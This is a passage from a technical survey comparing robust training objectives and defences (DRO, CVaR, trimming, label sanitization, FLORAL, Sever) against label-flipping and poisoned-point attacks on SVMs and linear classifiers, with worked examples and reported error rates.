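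They prove that deciding whether r is below a given number is NP-complete. The proof starts from vertex cover, the problem of finding a small set of nodes that touches every link in a network. Each node becomes a training point with label −1 and each link a training point with label +1, placed so that the test point can get the target label only if the attacker flips the label of at least one end of every link. They overlook the offset b in the printed proof. A classifier with weights of 3 on the node features, 0 on the remaining feature and b = −4 fits every original label and the target, so r is zero for any network. Adding more copies of the all-zero point with label +1 than there are nodes fixes the proof, so the result still holds.

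Since exact answers are out of reach for large datasets, Gupta and colleagues compute a range:

- For the lower bound, they split the training data into parts, find the minimum for each part with an integer program and add up the results. Any solution for the whole dataset has to change at least the minimum number of labels in every part.
- For the upper bound, they add many copies of the test point with the target label, train a classifier and count the original training labels that it gets wrong. Changing those labels would make the classifier a perfect fit.

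Across 15 datasets, the average upper bound ranged from 11 of 1,404 labels on the digits to 3,548 of 11,200 on loan data. On the largest dataset, which has 80,136 census records, the average upper bound was 2,542 labels, or 3%, and the average lower bound was 87. The average lower bound on the digits was 0.03. It was zero on several text datasets, probably because a linear classifier can usually fit any labels when a part of the data has fewer points than features.

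The range applies to r, which differs from the number of flips needed to change a trained SVM's prediction. If the best linear classifier already disagrees with a fifth of the labels, r counts all of those labels, though an attacker would not need to change them. On a set of tweets, the upper bound averaged 4,256 labels, while a rival method that uses knowledge of the learner proposed an average of 216 flips, which worked about half the time. On the digits, by contrast, changing the labels that the upper bound identifies produced the target prediction in only 17% of cases, because several classifiers can fit the new labels and training may pick one that still classifies the test point correctly.

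Gupta and colleagues also tried cleaning the data first, with a method that compares each label with those of its nearest neighbours. Cleaning did not raise the average upper or lower bounds, and measured robustness went up on two of the 15 datasets and down on the other 13.

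## How do robust training objectives limit the influence of bad data?

Filters and label cleaning change the data before training, while a robust objective changes only what training minimises. Researchers use "robust" for two opposite ideas, and an objective designed for one can worsen the problem that the other addresses.

### Two opposite aims

Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, separate the two ideas by when the data go wrong. In distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), the training data are sound but conditions may change after training. The learner prepares for the worst distribution Q close to the training distribution P:

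min over θ of max over Q near P of the average loss under Q.

In robust statistics, the damage is already in the training data and the learner tries to undo it. The inner maximum becomes a minimum:

min over θ of min over Q near P of the average loss under Q.

Suppose a classifier gives five training points margins of 3, 2, 1, 0.5 and −4. Their logistic losses are 0.05, 0.13, 0.31, 0.47 and 4.02, with an average of 1.00. Suppose also that one point is assumed to be false, but it isn't known which. Removing one point leaves an average loss between 0.24 and 1.23, depending on the point. An optimistic objective uses the lowest average, which drops the point at −4, while a pessimistic objective uses the highest, which keeps that point and drops the best-fitting one, at 3. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, call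 the pessimistic choice the opposite of robust estimation.

### Pessimistic objectives

The simplest pessimistic objective is conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. It is the average loss over the worst-fitting share s of the points, and it equals

min over η of [η + (1/s) × the average of max(0, ℓ(mᵢ) − η)].

With s = 0.4, CVaR in the example is the mean of the two highest losses, 2.25. CVaR is meant to protect minorities. If every group makes up at least a share s of the population, no group's average loss can exceed CVaR, so a learner can protect a group by minimizing CVaR, without knowing who belongs to it. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove this bound and a similar one for a related objective based on the χ² divergence.

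Another version lets an imagined adversary reweight all the points but charges for the change, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from equal weights. At a price of τ per unit, the worst case is

τ log(average of exp(ℓ(mᵢ)/τ)),

and each point's weight is proportional to exp(ℓ(mᵢ)/τ). If the adversary has a fixed limit δ on the divergence instead of a price, the learner adds τδ and minimises over τ as well. For the logistic loss with τ = 1, the expression simplifies to log(1 + the average of exp(−mᵢ)). Without a penalty on the weights, minimising it is the same as minimising AdaBoost's exponential loss, which did worst in Long and Servedio's experiments with false labels. Blanchet and colleagues also note that DRO can reproduce AdaBoost.

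Wasserstein DRO lets the adversary move points instead of reweighting them, as long as the average distance moved is at most δ. If only the features can move, the worst case for both the hinge and the logistic loss is

average loss + δ‖w‖.

This objective weights every point equally, so it does not concentrate on outliers as CVaR does. Any nonzero solution w is also the solution with the usual L2 penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² when λ = δ/‖w‖. An SVM with an L2 penalty is therefore already distributionally robust to shifts in the features.

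The ordinary SVM is also related to CVaR. *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine* (Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda, 2014) describes the ν-SVM, which gives the same classifiers as an ordinary SVM when the two methods' settings match. The ν-SVM minimises a weight penalty plus ν times the average negative margin over the worst-fitting share ν of the points. The SVMs that Alfa and Min-Max damage therefore already have a pessimistic objective, which focuses on the points they fit worst.

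### Optimistic objectives

Trimming keeps only the k points that fit best:

min over θ of min over sets S of k points of (1/k) Σ ℓ(mᵢ), summed over S.

In the example, dropping the worst point leaves an average of 0.24. Finding the exact best set of points to keep is hard in general. In *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, Shen and Sanghavi (2018) instead repeatedly select the points with the lowest current loss and retrain on them. They prove that in linear regression each round at least halves the distance to the true model, up to an error from ordinary noise. This holds if enough of the data are clean and the learner keeps a smaller share of the points than the clean share. The proof allows false outputs but not false features, so its setting is closer to label flips than to Min-Max.

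A bounded loss limits the influence of each point without fixing how many to drop. The simplest is min(c, ℓ(m)), where c is the cap. With c = 1, the example's average is 0.39. The ramp loss is a capped hinge loss, which *Safe Sample Screening for Robust Support Vector Machine* (2019) writes as the difference of two hinges,

max(0, 1 − m) − max(0, s − m), with s ≤ 0,

so that the cap is 1 − s. Once a point's margin falls below s, moving it further away has no effect on training.

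*Mitigating the Impact of Labeling Errors on Training via Rockafellian Relaxation* (Chen, Chern and colleagues, 2024) lets the learner move weight away from poorly fitting points, with a penalty of γ per unit of weight moved. The optimal solution takes all the weight from every point whose loss exceeds the lowest loss by more than γ and gives it to the best-fitting point. For a fixed classifier, the objective then equals the average of min(ℓ(mᵢ), lowest loss + γ), which is a capped loss whose cap changes during training. With γ = 1, the example's value is 0.40.

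These objectives differ most in how strongly the last point pulls on the model. A point's pull is its weight times the slope of its loss, and training multiplies this pull by the point's features. At margin m, the slope of the logistic loss has size 1/(1 + exp(m)), which is 0.05 at a margin of 3 and 0.98 at −4. The last column below sums the sizes of the pulls, ignoring their directions.

| Objective | Value | Weight of the point at −4 | Its share of the total pull |
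|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.00 | 20% | 55% |
| CVaR, worst two points | 2.25 | 50% | 72% |
| KL with τ = 1 | 2.50 | 92% | 98% |
| Trimmed, worst point dropped | 0.24 | 0% | 0% |
| Loss capped at 1 | 0.39 | 20% | 0% |

With the cap, the last point still counts towards the average, but small changes to the model don't affect its loss.

Kanamori and colleagues measure robustness by the breakdown point, the largest share of contamination at which the classifier still carries information about the clean data. Their robust SVM drops a share μ of the points, and its breakdown point is exactly μ if μ and ν satisfy certain inequalities, and lower otherwise. This guarantees that contamination below the breakdown point can't erase all information about the clean data, but it doesn't limit how much error an attacker can cause with that contamination.

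### Objectives built for label noise

Random flips distort the average hinge and logistic losses, as an earlier section showed. If the flip probability ρ is known, the learner can cancel the distortion. Weerasinghe and colleagues credit Natarajan and colleagues with two ways of modifying a loss to withstand random flips. One replaces ℓ(m) with

[(1 − ρ)ℓ(m) − ρℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ρ).

Averaging this corrected loss over random flips makes the ℓ(−m) terms cancel and leaves exactly ℓ(m).

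For the logistic loss, the correction simplifies to ℓ(m) − ρm/(1 − 2ρ), which is still convex, unlike the corrected hinge loss. At ρ = 0.2, the correction adds a constant pull of 1/3 towards a larger margin to every point. The point at −4 then pulls harder than before, but its share of the total falls from 55% to 38% because the other four points gain proportionally more. The correction therefore rebalances the whole dataset without identifying any false label. The extra pull grows quickly with ρ, reaching 2 per point at ρ = 0.4. This is twice the largest pull from the logistic loss itself, so chance variation in the labels has much more effect.

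The label-noise robust SVM (LN-SVM), which Biggio, Nelson and Laskov proposed in 2011, corrects the kernel instead. An SVM can be trained by choosing a weight αᵢ between 0 and C for each point to maximise

Σ αᵢ − ½ Σ αᵢαⱼ yᵢyⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ), subject to Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0,

where K is the dot product for a linear SVM. Under random flips, the expected product of two different labels shrinks by a factor of (1 − 2ρ)². A label multiplied by itself is always 1. LN-SVM therefore multiplies K(xᵢ, xⱼ) by (1 − 2ρ)² for i ≠ j and leaves K(xᵢ, xᵢ) unchanged. The factor is 0.64 at ρ = 0.1. The unchanged terms multiply αᵢ², so it becomes relatively costly to concentrate influence on a few points. More training points then become support vectors, the points with nonzero αᵢ. *Infinity-norm support vector machines against adversarial label contamination* pursues the same goal with a different penalty on the weights.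 Neither method removes a false point's influence, but both prevent a handful of points from deciding the boundary.

Wasserstein DRO can also include labels. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, charge the imagined adversary κ for each flipped label, so a budget of δ allows flipping a share of at most δ/κ. The learner minimises

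tδ + the average of [ℓ(mᵢ) + max(0, mᵢ − tκ)]

over w and t, with t ≥ ‖w‖. The problem is convex, and as κ grows it turns into logistic regression with the penalty δ‖w‖.

The extra term penalises large positive margins, because a flip does the most damage to a point that the model classifies confidently. With tκ = 2 in the example, the term affects only the point at 3. That point now favours a smaller margin, with a slope of 0.95, while the point at −4 has the same influence as before. The noise correction instead rewards large margins. Including label flips in the objective prepares the model for labels that may be wrong later. It doesn't correct training labels that are already wrong, although the smaller weights may reduce overfitting to them.

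### Combining outlier removal with DRO

A learner may face both problems at once, for example when its training data contains false labels and a minority group that will matter later. The robust SVM of Kanamori and colleagues was an early method for addressing both. It drops the share μ of points with the lowest margins and averages the next lowest, up to the share ν. With μ = 0.2 and ν = 0.6, it drops the example's point at −4 and averages the points at 0.5 and 1.

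Zhai and colleagues built DORO after finding that DRO training was unstable on real data and that 20% random label flips hurt it much more than they hurt ordinary training. In each batch, DORO discards a share of the points with the highest losses, applies CVaR or χ²-DRO to the rest, and takes a gradient step. In the five-point example, dropping the point with the highest loss and averaging the worst half of the others gives 0.39. If the losses have a bounded second moment on clean data, the exact minimiser of DORO's objective has a CVaR on that data that exceeds the best possible value by at most a constant times the square root of the contaminated share, and no learner can guarantee a better rate. The practical algorithm lacks this guarantee because it may not find the minimiser.

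Li and colleagues propose two checks for any method that combines outlier robustness with distributionally robust optimization (DRO). The method should reduce to ordinary outlier-robust learning when there is no distribution shift, and to ordinary DRO when there are no outliers. An earlier method that added outliers to the Wasserstein ball fails the first check because it becomes a variant of conditional value at risk (CVaR) as the allowed shift goes to zero.

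Li and colleagues' method treats the two problems separately. It starts from the Wasserstein objective, average loss + δ‖w‖, for the hinge or logistic loss. Training repeatedly requires an average of feature vectors, each multiplied by a bounded number, so a bad point can distort that average mainly through extreme features. The method therefore replaces the average with an estimate that tolerates a share ε of arbitrary vectors. If the clean features have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, the final objective is within a constant times σ‖w*‖√ε of the best possible value, where w* is the optimal w.

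The √ε comes from clusters of bad points that look normal. A cluster with a share ε of the points at a distance r from the centre adds about εr² to the variance. At r = σ/√ε, the added variance is σ², which is hard to distinguish from clean data, but the cluster still moves the average by σ√ε. With ε = 0.03, the cluster can sit 5.8 standard deviations away and shift the average by 0.17σ. The method is the first efficient one with a proof for both problems, but its guarantee may be too loose to help on data like Enron, where small shifts in many directions add up.

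Other recent work also combines the two ideas. Chen and colleagues have a version of Rockafellian relaxation that also perturbs each training input in the direction that raises its loss. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds a layer that filters out the worst-fitting observations, after its DRO method did worse than least squares with 5% outliers. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) addresses both subpopulation shift and outliers in models that predict the time until an event.

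### Predicted responses to the four contaminations

The table sets out what the formulas suggest each kind of objective should do, compared with ordinary training.

| Objective | Random flips | Gaussian noise | Alfa | Min-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, KL | Worse | Worse if a few rows are extreme | Probably worse | Much worse if the poison fits badly |
| Wasserstein, features only | Like a stronger L2 penalty | Limits the effect of extreme rows | Little protection | Little protection once a filter limits distance |
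| Trimmed, capped | Better | Better for a few extreme rows, no gain from mild noise on all rows | Better for few flips, unreliable for many | Better against the basic version, weak against the improved one |
| Corrected loss, LN-SVM | Better if ρ is about right | No clear gain | Little or no gain | Little or no gain |
| Outlier removal with DRO | Better than DRO alone | Better than DRO alone | As for trimming | As for trimming |

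Trimming works well against random label flips because the flips don't all push the classifier in the same direction. The first classifier is usually roughly right, so flipped points far from the boundary have high losses and the learner drops them. Flipped points near the boundary stay in the data but do little harm.

Large Gaussian noise on a few rows leaves some points far on the wrong side of the decision boundary, where trimming removes them, and others far on the correct side, where they have almost no loss. Mild noise on every row creates no distinct group to remove. It already acts much like an L2 penalty, so adding a Wasserstein penalty may shrink the weights too much. These data have no flipped labels, so there is no need to correct for them.

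DRO can fail badly under the basic Min-Max attack. In the earlier attack that added 12 points to 40 clean ones, only the poisoned points had any loss. Trimming 12 points removes exactly those and leaves the boundary unchanged. CVaR instead minimizes the average loss over the worst third, which is 17 points. The 12 poisoned points outweigh the five clean ones in that group, and the solution is w = 0, a classifier that does not distinguish between the classes.

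### When bad points fit well

Trimming and capping both depend on bad points having high losses. Alfa searches for labels that the contaminated classifier fits well, and improved Min-Max selects points with low loss under its decoy. If either attack succeeds, the points with the highest losses may be genuine.

This happens with the 20-point SVM from the section on Alfa. Alfa flipped points A and C, and the retrained classifier misclassified C and all nine points at (1, 1). Measured against the contaminated labels, C has a margin of 0.025 and A has −0.001, while the nine genuine points at (1, 1) each have −0.003. A learner that drops the two worst-fitting points therefore discards two of those nine and keeps both flipped points. After retraining, all nine still fit worst, so the search stops. The classifier is now wrong on 11 of the 20 original labels, one more than before. A hinge loss capped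 at 1 also removes the influence of all nine genuine points if training starts from the same poisoned classifier.

The exact solution to the trimmed problem drops A and C, which gives the lowest trimmed objective of any pair, and the resulting classifier gets all 20 original labels right. The alternating search fails here because it starts from a classifier that the attack has already changed. Similarly, when the bad points follow a consistent rule of their own, Shen and Sanghavi's guarantee requires the starting model to be close enough to the true rule.

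Even exact trimming can choose the wrong points. Suppose the learner drops as many points as the attacker added. It can keep the clean classifier and drop the poison, or adopt the decoy, keep the poison and drop the clean points that the decoy fits worst. Dropping those clean points lowers the decoy's loss, so the attack succeeds if the decoy's loss on the remaining clean points, plus its small loss on the poison, is lower than the clean classifier's loss on all the clean points. The loss filter that Koh and colleagues tested amounts to one round of trimming within each class, and improved Min-Max still raised the error on Enron to more than 20%.

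Noise corrections have a different weakness: they rely on false labels cancelling out on average, and an attacker chooses flips that do not cancel. In the 20-point example, the strong penalty keeps every margin on the sloping part of the hinge loss, so correcting for ρ = 0.1, the true share of flips, only multiplies both weights by 1.25. The predictions do not change, so the classifier still makes the same ten errors.

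Pessimistic objectives could in principle help when the poison fits too well, because they give more weight to the genuine points that fit badly. If an attack adds εn points to n clean ones and CVaR averages the n highest losses, that average is at least as high as the average clean loss, so the learner minimises an upper bound on the clean loss. The protection is limited, because the poison regains its full weight once the model moves away from the decoy and fits the poison badly. CVaR can also collapse when it averages a smaller share of the losses. In the 20-point example with Alfa's two flips, CVaR over the worst half gives classifier weights of exactly zero.

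A defence can judge points on something other than their loss, so that a low loss doesn't protect a poisoned point. Weerasinghe and colleagues use local intrinsic dimensionality, which describes how the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. They estimate how likely each point's dimensionality is among benign points and among attacked points, and use the ratio of the two likelihoods as the point's weight in an SVM. However, the defender needs a good estimate of what attacked points look like.

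### The costs of discounting points

The first drawback of trimmed and bounded losses is that they aren't convex, so they can have several local minima. The 20-point example shows that a standard search may stop at a bad one. *Robust and sparse support vector machine via hybrid truncated loss* (2026) treats harder optimisation as a consequence of using a bounded loss. Kanamori and colleagues write their objective as the difference of two convex functions and solve a series of convex problems. Their algorithm stops after finitely many rounds, but not necessarily at the best solution. DRO and the corrected logistic loss don't have this drawback.

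The learner also has to guess how much of the data is bad. Trimming too little leaves false points in place, and a corrected loss with too high a ρ overcorrects. If the true flip rate is 0.1, the expected logistic loss without correction is ℓ(m) + 0.1m. Correcting for a rate of 0.2 changes it to ℓ(m) − 0.17m, a larger distortion in the other direction. Chen and colleagues can set γ from an estimate of the contaminated share, but the learner still needs a source for that estimate, and an attacker has no reason to keep the contamination below it.

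Discarding high-loss points may do the most harm when it removes rare but valid ones, which a model often fits badly for the same reason that it fits false points badly. Zhai and colleagues used CelebA, a set of face photographs in which the smallest group they defined makes up about 0.8% of the data. Discarding the 1% of photographs with the highest losses could remove that whole group. They conjecture that about 0.5% of the dataset is noise, so it would be hard to remove the errors without also removing people DRO is supposed to protect.

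## How do robust classifiers perform under these four kinds of contamination?

A fair test of a robust method compares its error on clean test data with that of an ordinary classifier trained on the same contaminated data. It includes a run without contamination, because robust training can raise the error when the training data is clean. It also includes an adaptive attack, which the attacker computes against the defence rather than ordinary training. Published comparisons often leave out the adaptive attack, and most cover only one or two kinds of contamination.

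*Defending SVMs against Poisoning Attacks* (2020) covers two of the four kinds of contamination, Alfa and Min-Max. Its defence cleans the data with DBSCAN, a clustering method that separates dense groups of points from isolated ones, and does not change the training objective. Results for other defences come from separate experiments with different datasets, budgets and kernels, so the methods are hard to rank.

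### Random flips and Gaussian noise

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert included LN-SVM in their 2012 experiments with Alfa. LN-SVM corrects the kernel for an assumed rate of random flips. They report that it was resilient to random flips, as designed, but give no figures.

Cui, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning*, use a relative of DRO called robust satisficing. Instead of fixing how far the data may shift, the learner sets a target loss τ and looks for the classifier with the smallest k such that

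average loss under Q ≤ τ + k × (distance from Q to the training data), for every distribution Q.

A small k means the loss rises slowly as the data change. If only the features can move, and the method uses the Wasserstein distance and hinge loss, then k can't be smaller than ‖w‖, so the method finds the smallest weights whose average training loss meets the target. That is an ordinary SVM with an L2 penalty, except that the learner chooses a target loss instead of λ.

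Cui and colleagues tested their method on 50 synthetic training points and randomly flipped 0 to 30% of the labels. The method usually did better than ordinary training, but did worse in one setting at high flip rates. With so few points, a linear classifier can easily overfit false labels, so much of the gain may come from the stronger penalty.

Changing the type of model can help more than changing the objective. In Khan and Abusaqer's MNIST tests, the linear classifiers lost five to seven percentage points of accuracy when 20% of the labels were false. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost at most 0.75 points at any flip rate. A robust linear method that reduced the linear classifiers' loss by two or three points would still lose more accuracy than the forest.

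None of these studies adds Gaussian noise to the features. The closest evidence is Du and Yang's report that an SVM with a bounded loss outperformed classical SVMs on noisy data. That result doesn't show whether a bounded loss helps with mild noise on every row or only with large noise on a few. A proper test would need both kinds of noise. The researcher would also have to retune λ for the ordinary SVM at each noise level, because feature noise already acts like an L2 penalty and the old λ may be too large.

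### Early defences against chosen flips

LN-SVM was built to handle random flips. Xiao and colleagues adapted Alfa to attack it and found that LN-SVM "still greatly suffers". They conclude that methods designed for random label noise may rely on assumptions that are too optimistic for deliberate attacks. Without figures, it is unclear whether LN-SVM did better than an ordinary SVM under the same number of deliberately chosen flips.

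*Infinity-norm support vector machines against adversarial label contamination* reports a significant improvement in security on a malware-detection task. Its method has the same goal as LN-SVM but uses a different weight penalty.

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, correct suspicious labels before training. Their method finds each training point's k nearest neighbours and gives the point their most common label if at least a fraction η of them share it. They reason that harmful flips tend to lie far from the decision boundary, where a false label differs from most of the labels around it.

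The label-flipping attack chooses labels to flip one at a time. At each step, it tries flipping each remaining label, retrains the classifier each time, and keeps the flip that most increases the loss on held-out data. Flipping 20 of 100 labels this way takes 1,810 training runs. The classifier was linear and used the hinge loss. The results are averages over ten random splits of each dataset, with 100 training points per split.

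With 20% of the labels flipped, the classifier's error rose to 2.8 times its clean level on a breast-cancer dataset, 6.0 times on the MNIST digits 1 and 7, and 4.5 times on a spam dataset. Relabelling brought the error back close to its clean level on the cancer and spam data but left it slightly higher on MNIST. On clean data, relabelling raised the error a little, because it also changes some correct labels where the classes overlap.

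A larger k worked better when many labels were false, but slightly worse when few were. Paudice and colleagues chose k on a trusted validation set of 100 points, the same size as the training set. They assume that defenders can usually check a small amount of data by hand, but here the defender could also have trained on those 100 trusted points. A comparison with a classifier trained only on the trusted data would show how much the relabelled data added.

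The attack did not take relabelling into account. Relabelling can miss a cluster of flipped points, because a flipped point keeps its false label if most of its neighbours are flipped too. Genuine points nearby may then receive false labels. Paudice and colleagues leave attacks that coordinate their points to future research.

### How FLORAL trains against label flips

Adversarial training usually means training a neural network on inputs that an attacker has altered to fool it. FLORAL, the method in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, alters labels instead. It trains a kernel SVM by adjusting the weights αᵢ of the training points directly. Each round works as follows:

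1. Take the B points with the largest αᵢ.
2. Flip the labels of k of them at random. In the experiments, B = 2k.
3. Take one gradient step on the SVM objective, using the flipped labels.
4. Adjust the αᵢ so that they lie between 0 and C and satisfy Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0 with the current labels.
5. Return to the original labels and start the next round.

The researchers considered a simpler version of FLORAL, in which the learner minimises its loss under the label flips that increase it most. They rejected this version partly because these flips always fall on the points furthest from the boundary. FLORAL's internal attacker instead searches for the points with the most influence on the SVM.

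If the training data already contain false labels, some of FLORAL's flips restore the true ones. On Moon, a synthetic two-feature dataset of two interlocking crescents, FLORAL reversed 25 to 35% of the poisoned labels. It is likely to select false labels with low margins, since the SVM gives those points the maximum weight, C, but it has no basis for selecting those the SVM fits with a margin above 1, because their weight is zero. This is a weakness against Alfa, which chooses flips that the contaminated classifier fits well.

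### FLORAL under Alfa

The researchers trained each method on 500 Moon points whose labels Alfa had flipped. All the SVMs used an RBF kernel with C = 10. The comparison included LN-SVM, label sanitization and two other defences, Curie and K-LID. Curie clusters the training data with DBSCAN and removes points that look out of place in their cluster. K-LID weights each point by its local intrinsic dimensionality, following Weerasinghe and colleagues. The table gives the test error in percent at the end of training, averaged over five data splits.

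| Method | No flips | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 3.2 | 5.4 | 10.7 | 25.0 |
| FLORAL | 3.4 | 5.0 | 9.8 | 23.7 |
| LN-SVM | 6.0 | 5.8 | 9.3 | 27.1 |
| Label sanitization | 11.9 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 26.0 |
| Curie | 5.9 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 25.9 |
| K-LID | 3.4 | 5.8 | 9.3 | 27.1 |

(The paper abbreviates label sanitization as "LS-SVM", which elsewhere usually means a least-squares SVM.)

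FLORAL beat the ordinary SVM at every contamination level, but by only 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points. Label sanitization did much better than either at 5% and 10%. At 25%, FLORAL had the lowest error, but no method came close to its performance without contamination. The ordinary SVM's error nearly equalled the share of flipped labels at each level, which we would expect if Alfa had flipped the labels in whole regions and the SVM had learned them. Relabelling by neighbours presumably fails at 25% because most neighbours inside a large flipped region also have false labels.

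Label sanitization's 11.9% error on clean data should be read with caution, since it is higher than the method's error with 10% of the labels flipped. The relabelling step doesn't depend on the SVM's kernel, yet with a wider kernel the clean error was only 4.8%, the same as the ordinary SVM's. The 11.9% therefore probably reflects a particular setting rather than a general effect of relabelling. LN-SVM and K-LID have identical errors at all three contamination levels, which suggests that they had almost the same effect in this implementation.

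FLORAL's advantage was larger under some other attacks. When the researchers flipped the labels of the Moon points furthest from a linear classifier's boundary, FLORAL cut the error from 17.7% to 8.3% at a flip rate of 15% and from 22.9% to 13.5% at 20%. Alfa-tilt, an attack designed to rotate the boundary, raised the error on the MNIST digits 1 and 7 to 28.7% for the ordinary SVM and 21.2% for FLORAL when 25% of the labels were flipped. Against Paudice and colleagues' greedy attack on Moon, FLORAL had a higher error than the ordinary SVM at 5% (4.6% against 3.3%) but a lower one at 25% (9.7% against 17.8%).

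### How Sever finds points that pull together

FLORAL and label sanitization address false labels. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) addresses added points whose features the attacker controls, as in Min-Max. Its filter works with any gradient-based training method. It relies on the idea that harmful points must have large gradients in similar directions, because otherwise their effects on the weights would cancel out.

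Sever works in rounds:

1. Train the classifier on the current data.
2. Compute each point's gradient, which is its pull on the weights.
3. Subtract the average gradient from each one.
4. Find the direction v in which the resulting vectors vary most.
5. Score each point by the square of its component along v, remove the highest-scoring points and start again.

The 20-point example from the Alfa section shows how Sever differs from ranking points by loss. Alfa had flipped A and C, and a learner that dropped the two worst-fitting points discarded two genuine points and kept both flipped ones. The strong penalty in that example keeps every margin below 1, so each point's gradient has the same length as its feature vector. The gradients vary most along the direction of about (0.69, 0.72), where A scores 38.7, C scores 23.4, B scores 4.7 and every other point scores at most 2.4. Sever therefore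 removes only the two flipped points, and the retrained SVM classifies all 20 correctly.

However, A and C also have the longest feature vectors, so a filter on length alone would have found them. Sever would also have removed them from the clean data, where they have the highest scores too. That does no harm in this example, but it shows that a high score means an unusually strong pull, not necessarily a false label.

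Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that if the gradients of the good points have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, Sever ends near a solution of the clean training problem, where the remaining gradient is at most a constant times σ√ε. This bound does not grow with the number of features. For the hinge and logistic losses, they prove that a version of the method gets within ε^(1/4) of the lowest possible average loss, up to constant and logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.01, ε^(1/4) is about 0.32, so the theoretical guarantee is much weaker than the experimental results.

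### Sever on poisoned spam data

The researchers trained linear SVMs on the Enron emails and generated poisoned data with Koh and colleagues' attack, using 96 settings. They compared Sever with six alternatives: no defence, three filters based on loss or gradient size, a distance filter, and RANSAC, which trains on random subsets and keeps the best result.

With 1% poisoned points added, Sever's error reached 7.3% under the worst attack, compared with 13.4 to 20.5% for the six alternatives. The SVM's error without poison was 3%. No single attack defeated all six alternatives, so testing with only one attack could have made some of them look safe.

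At 3% contamination, Sever's worst error was 13.5%, lower than that of the alternatives. Its error was at most 7% in 42 of the 48 attacks. The other six included poisoned emails that the first trained SVM classified correctly with a margin of at least 1. These emails had a gradient of zero, so Sever could not detect them. Removing other poisoned emails moved the boundary and gave these emails large gradients, but the experiments allowed only two rounds of removal, which was too few. With a third round and fewer removals per round, the error in all six attacks was at most 7.4%.

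The third round is a sensible fix, but the researchers added it after seeing which attacks succeeded. An attacker who knew about it could try to hide some poisoned points for longer. The finding also shows why applying a filter only once, as Koh and colleagues did, may give a misleading result.

On synthetic data with 500 features, an SVM trained on clean data had an error of 5.8%. Attacks chosen to defeat the loss filter raised the filter's error above 30% with 1.5% added points, while Sever stayed close to the clean error. Sever's error reached 9.05% under the attacks that were worst for it, with up to 3% added points.

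### The results together

The table brings together the main comparisons. Errors are percentages on clean test data unless it says otherwise.

| Method and data | Contamination | Budget | Error of ordinary training | Error of robust training | Adaptive attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust satisficing, synthetic | Random flips | 0–30% flipped | No matched figure | Lower in most settings | Not applicable |
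| LN-SVM, real data | Random flips | Not given | Not given | Resilient, no figures | Not applicable |
| LN-SVM, real data | Alfa | Not given | Not given | Suffers greatly, no figures | Yes |
| Label sanitization, three datasets | Greedy flips | 20% flipped | 2.8 to 6.0 times clean error | Close to clean error | No |
| FLORAL, Moon | Alfa | 10% flipped | 10.7 | 9.8 | No |
| FLORAL, Moon | Alfa | 25% flipped | 25.0 | 23.7 | No |
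| FLORAL, MNIST 1 and 7 | Alfa-tilt | 25% flipped | 28.7 | 21.2 | No |
| Sever, Enron | Added points | 1% added | 13.4–20.5, including five other defences | 7.3 | Worst of 96 settings, not recomputed |
| Sever, Enron | Added points | 3% added | Above 13.5 | 13.5 with two rounds, about 7 with three | Worst of the settings, not recomputed |

Sever has the clearest gain, and its test was harder than most because the researchers reported the attacks that hurt it most. But Sever cleans the data between rounds of ordinary training, so its gain does not show that a trimmed or capped loss would work as well. The loss filter, which is closer to those objectives, did badly in the same experiments.

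### Tests that favour the defence

The non-adaptive attacks in the table may make defences look stronger than they are. In Zhao and colleagues' transfer experiments on the Skin dataset, for example, a linear SVM looked robust to flips computed against an RBF SVM, but flips computed against the linear SVM itself did far more damage.

A defence can also do better when the attack matches it. In one MNIST test, the researchers poisoned the data with the same rule that FLORAL uses during training, flipping random labels among the points with the largest αᵢ. With 10% of the labels flipped, FLORAL cut the error from 8.0% to 2.2%. Under alfa-tilt, which FLORAL does not imitate, it cut the error from 3.0% to 1.8%.

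The choice of ordinary classifier also matters. The FLORAL experiments include IMDB film reviews, with features from the language model RoBERTa. With 40% of the labels flipped, RoBERTa itself had an error of 22.8%, an ordinary SVM on RoBERTa's features had 14.2%, and FLORAL had 13.6%. Replacing RoBERTa's classifier with an SVM therefore reduced the error by 8.6 points, and robust training reduced it by another 0.6.

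Tuning can give the defender information that a real one would lack:

- **Contamination rate.** The researchers set LN-SVM, Curie and label sanitization according to the true share of flipped labels. Sever removed a share of points calculated from the true ε. At ε = 0.03 on Enron, this meant about 5% of each class in each of two rounds.
- **Clean data.** Diakonikolas and colleagues chose the SVM's regularisation on uncorrupted data. Paudice and colleagues chose the number of neighbours on a trusted validation set.
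- **Test results.** For the main Moon comparison, the FLORAL researchers tried several values of k and reported the best-performing one. FLORAL did better with a small budget B on clean data and a larger one on badly contaminated data, so the best value depends on something the defender may not know.

The FLORAL paper also reports each method's best accuracy on clean test data at any point during training. By this measure, FLORAL's error under Alfa at 10% was 4.6% instead of 9.8%, and the ordinary SVM's was 8.6% instead of 10.7%, so FLORAL's apparent advantage grows from 0.9 to 4.0 points. A defender could get that benefit only by knowing when to stop training, which requires clean data. This suggests that a small trusted set could make FLORAL considerably more useful.

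Using the true contamination rate can be fair because it gives each baseline its best chance, which is the reason FLORAL gives for doing so. But the results describe a defender who knows the rate. A more realistic test would fix the setting in advance, for example at 10%, and measure the error when the true rate is 0, 5 or 25%.

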